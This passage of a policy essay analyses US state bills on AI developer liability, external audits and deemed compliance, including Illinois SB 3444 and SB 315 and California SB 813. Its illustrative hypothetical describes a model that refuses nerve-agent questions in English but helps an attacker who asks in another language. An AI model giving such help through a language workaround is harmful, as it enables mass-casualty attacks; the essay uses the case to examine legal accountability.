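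Other critics distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture also applies here. Anthropic already has METR in its offices, so a law requiring evaluators would require little change from Anthropic, while rivals would have to start from nothing. Congress should therefore be careful about letting Anthropic write the details. But Amodei's plan would also give outsiders a legal right to examine Anthropic, which a company would be unlikely to want if its only aim were to avoid scrutiny.

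How much a law improved on what METR has now would depend on its details. A law that required embedded evaluators but let companies keep refusing requests and redacting what they liked would mainly extend Anthropic's arrangement to less willing companies. A stronger law would let a regulator read the redacted evidence. It would also specify who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold when the evaluators think it has and the company disagrees, a decision that belonged to Anthropic alone in August.

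## Whether published AI safeguards should limit liability or displace other rules

People harmed by Anthropic's models could still sue the company, even though nobody could overrule its reading of its own threshold. Few American officials can inspect an AI developer, so lawsuits are a large part of the outside oversight developers face. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in California and Illinois considered blocking some of those lawsuits if the developer had published its safeguards or had a private body certify them.

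### What SB 3444 would have excused

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report summarising its test results. The developer would have had to follow the protocol before releasing the model and publish the report with the model.

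The bill defined its main terms as follows:

- A frontier model was one whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing.
- A critical harm was death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.
- The model had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways. Either somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

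The safe harbour therefore applied only to disasters. Victims of a careless developer could have sued if its model had seriously injured 99 people, but not if it had seriously injured 100. If each victim would have won $1 million, the hundredth injury would have reduced what the developer owed from $99 million to nothing.

Suppose a company's protocol commits it to testing whether a new model will help someone make a nerve agent. The company asks 500 questions in English, and the model refuses them all. Nobody at the company thinks of trying other languages, although its competitors routinely test in them. The company publishes its protocol and a summary of the results, then releases the model. Six months later, a group gets the model's help by asking in another language, and its attack on a train seriously injures 150 people.

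Under ordinary negligence law, the passengers could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested other languages. They might lose, because they would have to prove that the model's help made a difference and that the company should answer for somebody else's crime. But they could put the argument to a jury. SB 3444 would have ended the case, because the company had followed its protocol, published both documents, and been careless rather than reckless. (Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that you know about.)

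If an engineer had warned about other languages and a manager had overruled her, the passengers might have been able to prove recklessness. The company would therefore have been safer in court if none of its staff had noticed the problem.

Several details of the bill made the conditions even easier to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, and nobody had to judge whether the tests were adequate. The developer had to state whether it would use outside testers, but it did not have to use any. It could remove trade secrets without showing them to an official. The protocol had to describe how the developer would watch for harm after release, but the developer had to follow the protocol only until release. The developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

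A hospital that skips breach notices has to prove that it encrypted the stolen files, which is good evidence that the patients are safe. SB 3444 would have required a developer to prove that it had a plan and followed it. Experts who spoke to Fortune called this bar "very low".

American law also limits liability for nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to buy insurance and, after a serious accident, to pay into a shared fund for the victims. That fund could total more than $10 billion. SB 3444 created no fund, so the passengers would have had to look for other help with their medical bills.

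### OpenAI changes its position

Cutinello, reporting on an Illinois hearing about the bill, described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company's support drew national attention in April 2026, when journalists wrote about it, including Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. According to PPC Land, the support was a shift for OpenAI, which until then had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

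Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence about this bill because the question, as Wisor described it, did not include the conditions a company would have to meet. But it suggests legislators would have had trouble defending the safe harbour to voters.

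In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints her explanation from the newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped to coordinate safety rules and bring state law closer to emerging national standards. The company had said nothing about the safe harbour, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

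This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The publication rules were only conditions for the safe harbour, so a developer that published nothing would have broken no rule. If legislators had deleted the safe harbour and changed nothing else, developers would have had practically no duties left. OpenAI may have expected legislators to turn the conditions into duties. That would fit its support for SB 315, a much stronger bill that Anthropic also endorsed.

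SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A week later the legislature passed SB 315.

### The audit that Illinois requires instead

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Legislators had removed an audit requirement from California's SB 53 before passing it, and Miller's extract from Transformer reports that industry opposition led to the removal of a similar requirement from New York's RAISE Act.

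The Illinois law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and update it every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes how the Illinois audit will work. The developer hires the auditor and must provide whatever material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important departures, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real authority. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts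 of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

The audit would catch a company that promised 500 tests and ran 50. It might not help with the company in the example, which ran every test it had promised, because the auditor mainly checks compliance and doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have government examiners judge both compliance and the framework itself.

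Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, but people hurt by an AI system can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, as Legal Examiner explains. If the audit misses a problem, a court can still consider it. The company also risks penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of SB 315 and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. Those sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the risk of a large negligence claim may well be a stronger reason to be careful.

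### California's certificate

California's SB 813 was meant to make the safe harbour harder to earn. Under the March 2025 version, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations would certify AI models and applications. The state attorney general would choose these bodies after studying their plans for auditing developers. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the bill as voluntary, with legal protection for developers that met the standards.

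That protection was an affirmative defence, a reason for a defendant to win even if the accusation is true. A certificate in force at the time of the injury would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. In some ways the protection went further than SB 3444. It covered small injuries as well as disasters, it excused recklessness, and it protected companies that used a certified product as well as those that built it.

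The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) uses a hypothetical case to explain what was wrong with this. A company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer, and the bill's only penalty would be that the certifier might lose its licence.

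The staff thought developers with certificates would have little reason to look for new dangers or do more than the minimum. Companies using the software would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers at all, since what they learned might help to prove intent. Certifiers would compete for customers, perhaps by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

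McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The committee approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025. The presumption would probably have helped developers less than it might seem, because a person suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless.

The presumption was gone by January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection and gives no reason for the change. It still repeats an old warning about what the presumption might cost the courts. The most likely explanation for the change is that the protection had too little support. Lawyers for injured consumers opposed it. Technology trade groups also opposed the bill, mostly because they found its criteria unclear and thought it shut industry out of the certifying bodies.

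Newsom signed a much milder bill on 9 September 2026. The table compares it with the first version.

| | March 2025 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private reviewers | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the reviewers do | Certify models and applications | Assess the risks of AI systems |
| Must developers use them? | No | No |
| Effect on a lawsuit | Defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional | Counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

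Little of the liability protection survives in the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. An audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable. The rule on audits changes little, since companies could already cite good industry standards in their defence, as the consumer lawyers pointed out in 2025. It may even help plaintiffs if the audit found a problem that the developer then ignored.

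With the reward gone, developers have less reason to volunteer. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives". But the Illinois law may supply one, because large developers will need auditors there from 2028. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising competent auditors, which could help those developers choose them.

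### What legislators might get in return

The argument for a safe harbour is stronger than it looks from SB 3444 alone. A jury judges a safety decision only after a disaster, when the missing test looks obvious. A developer that can't predict what a jury will call reasonable may spend too little on safety, or spend heavily on paperwork that protects nobody. Pillsbury, a law firm, thought California's original bill would reduce this uncertainty and encourage responsible development. Ball's proposal for private certification is a more careful version, with yearly audits and exceptions for recklessness and deceit.

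American law sometimes accepts this exchange. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved after its most thorough review, which took about 1,200 hours on average. In 1996 the Court had allowed lawsuits over devices that the FDA cleared through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a new device resembled an old one. SB 3444 also had a quick route for models that resembled older ones, but the developer made the comparison itself.

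So a legislature could reasonably give more protection for a deeper examination. But even the FDA's full review can miss a defect, and a patient injured by an approved device may then receive no compensation. This problem is worse for AI because a developer can update a model soon after an examiner finishes reviewing it, and no test for dangerous AI capabilities is yet as reliable as the best tests for medical devices.

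Supporters can also argue that a safe harbour encourages openness. A detailed safety plan gives opposing lawyers a list of promises to check, so a cautious company may prefer to publish a vague one. That is a real problem, but SB 3444 would have rewarded a vague plan just as much as a detailed one. Legislators could instead protect the disclosure itself, much as American courts already protect repairs. If a shop fixes its stairs after a customer falls, the customer usually can't use the repair as proof that the shop was careless, because that might discourage owners from making repairs. A similar rule could stop lawyers from using a company's decision to publish a newly discovered risk as proof of fault, while leaving them free to use any other evidence.

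Neither limiting liability nor displacing other rules makes a safeguard plan work. Even if the company in the train example had published every question and answer from its tests, its model would still have answered in another language. Publishing would have helped only if an outsider had noticed the gap and the company then had a reason to fix it.

### Accepting another government's rules

Deemed compliance raises a different problem, because the developer still has to meet a standard but somebody else sets it. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, Lehane asked Newsom to accept the European code or a federal safety agreement. He had a reasonable case, since having the same few specialists repeat their tests for every state makes little sense.

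SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, gave Lehane much less than he wanted. It allows deemed compliance only for the duty to report serious safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard must notify the Office, and failing to meet that standard then violates California law. Developers must still publish a framework and follow it, even if they have signed commitments with the EU or the federal government.

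SB 3444 was much closer to Lehane's request. A developer with a suitable protocol would have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the European code or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to let the agency examine the developer's models and publish information about those already released. But the models did not have to pass any test. Even if the agency had found a dangerous weakness, the developer would still have qualified for the safe harbour unless it responded recklessly.

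The bill also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If California had adopted Lehane's proposal, a developer could have complied there by signing one federal agreement, and that might then have counted as compliance in Illinois. Each state might have assumed that another government was checking the developer, while the federal agency had promised only to look at the developer's models. Compliance in Illinois would have protected the developer from lawsuits over mass deaths, which Lehane's letter had not requested from California.

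### Would one national law be better?

Congress could go further and override state AI laws altogether. The strongest argument for this is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so it has to satisfy the strictest state's rules everywhere. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork.

Other lawyers see less of a problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois, California and New York use the same basic template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. The laws differ in places. For example, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report most serious incidents and California gives them 15 days, but a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Differing state laws do more damage when they conflict, which TechNet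 warned could happen if Ohio, Connecticut and other states each defined best practice for auditors in their own way.

Congress has considered two different ways of overriding the states. One was in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety standard in their place, so developers would have been exempt from those laws whether or not they had safeguards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July.

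President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and he asked his advisers to propose a national law that would override state laws that conflicted with his policy. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring.

A better deal would replace state rules with federal ones that are at least as strong. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee, the draft would require large developers to bring in a federally licensed reviewer twice a year and give the reviewer access to unredacted documents. The reviewer would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework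 was adequate, which is more than Illinois requires.

If Congress passed such a rule, developers would have a good argument for ending the Illinois audit requirement, because the federal audit would do the same job more thoroughly. Their argument for ending negligence lawsuits would be much weaker. Negligence is also mostly a matter of state law, so a broadly worded federal override could end those lawsuits by accident or leave judges to work out what Congress meant. A careful bill would specify whether people can still sue.

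None of these proposals had become law by 9 September. That day, McNerney said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to lead on assessing AI's risks. In November, Amodei was still asking Congress to require outside checks. The Illinois audit requirement does not begin until 2028, so Congress could still replace it before any developer has to comply.
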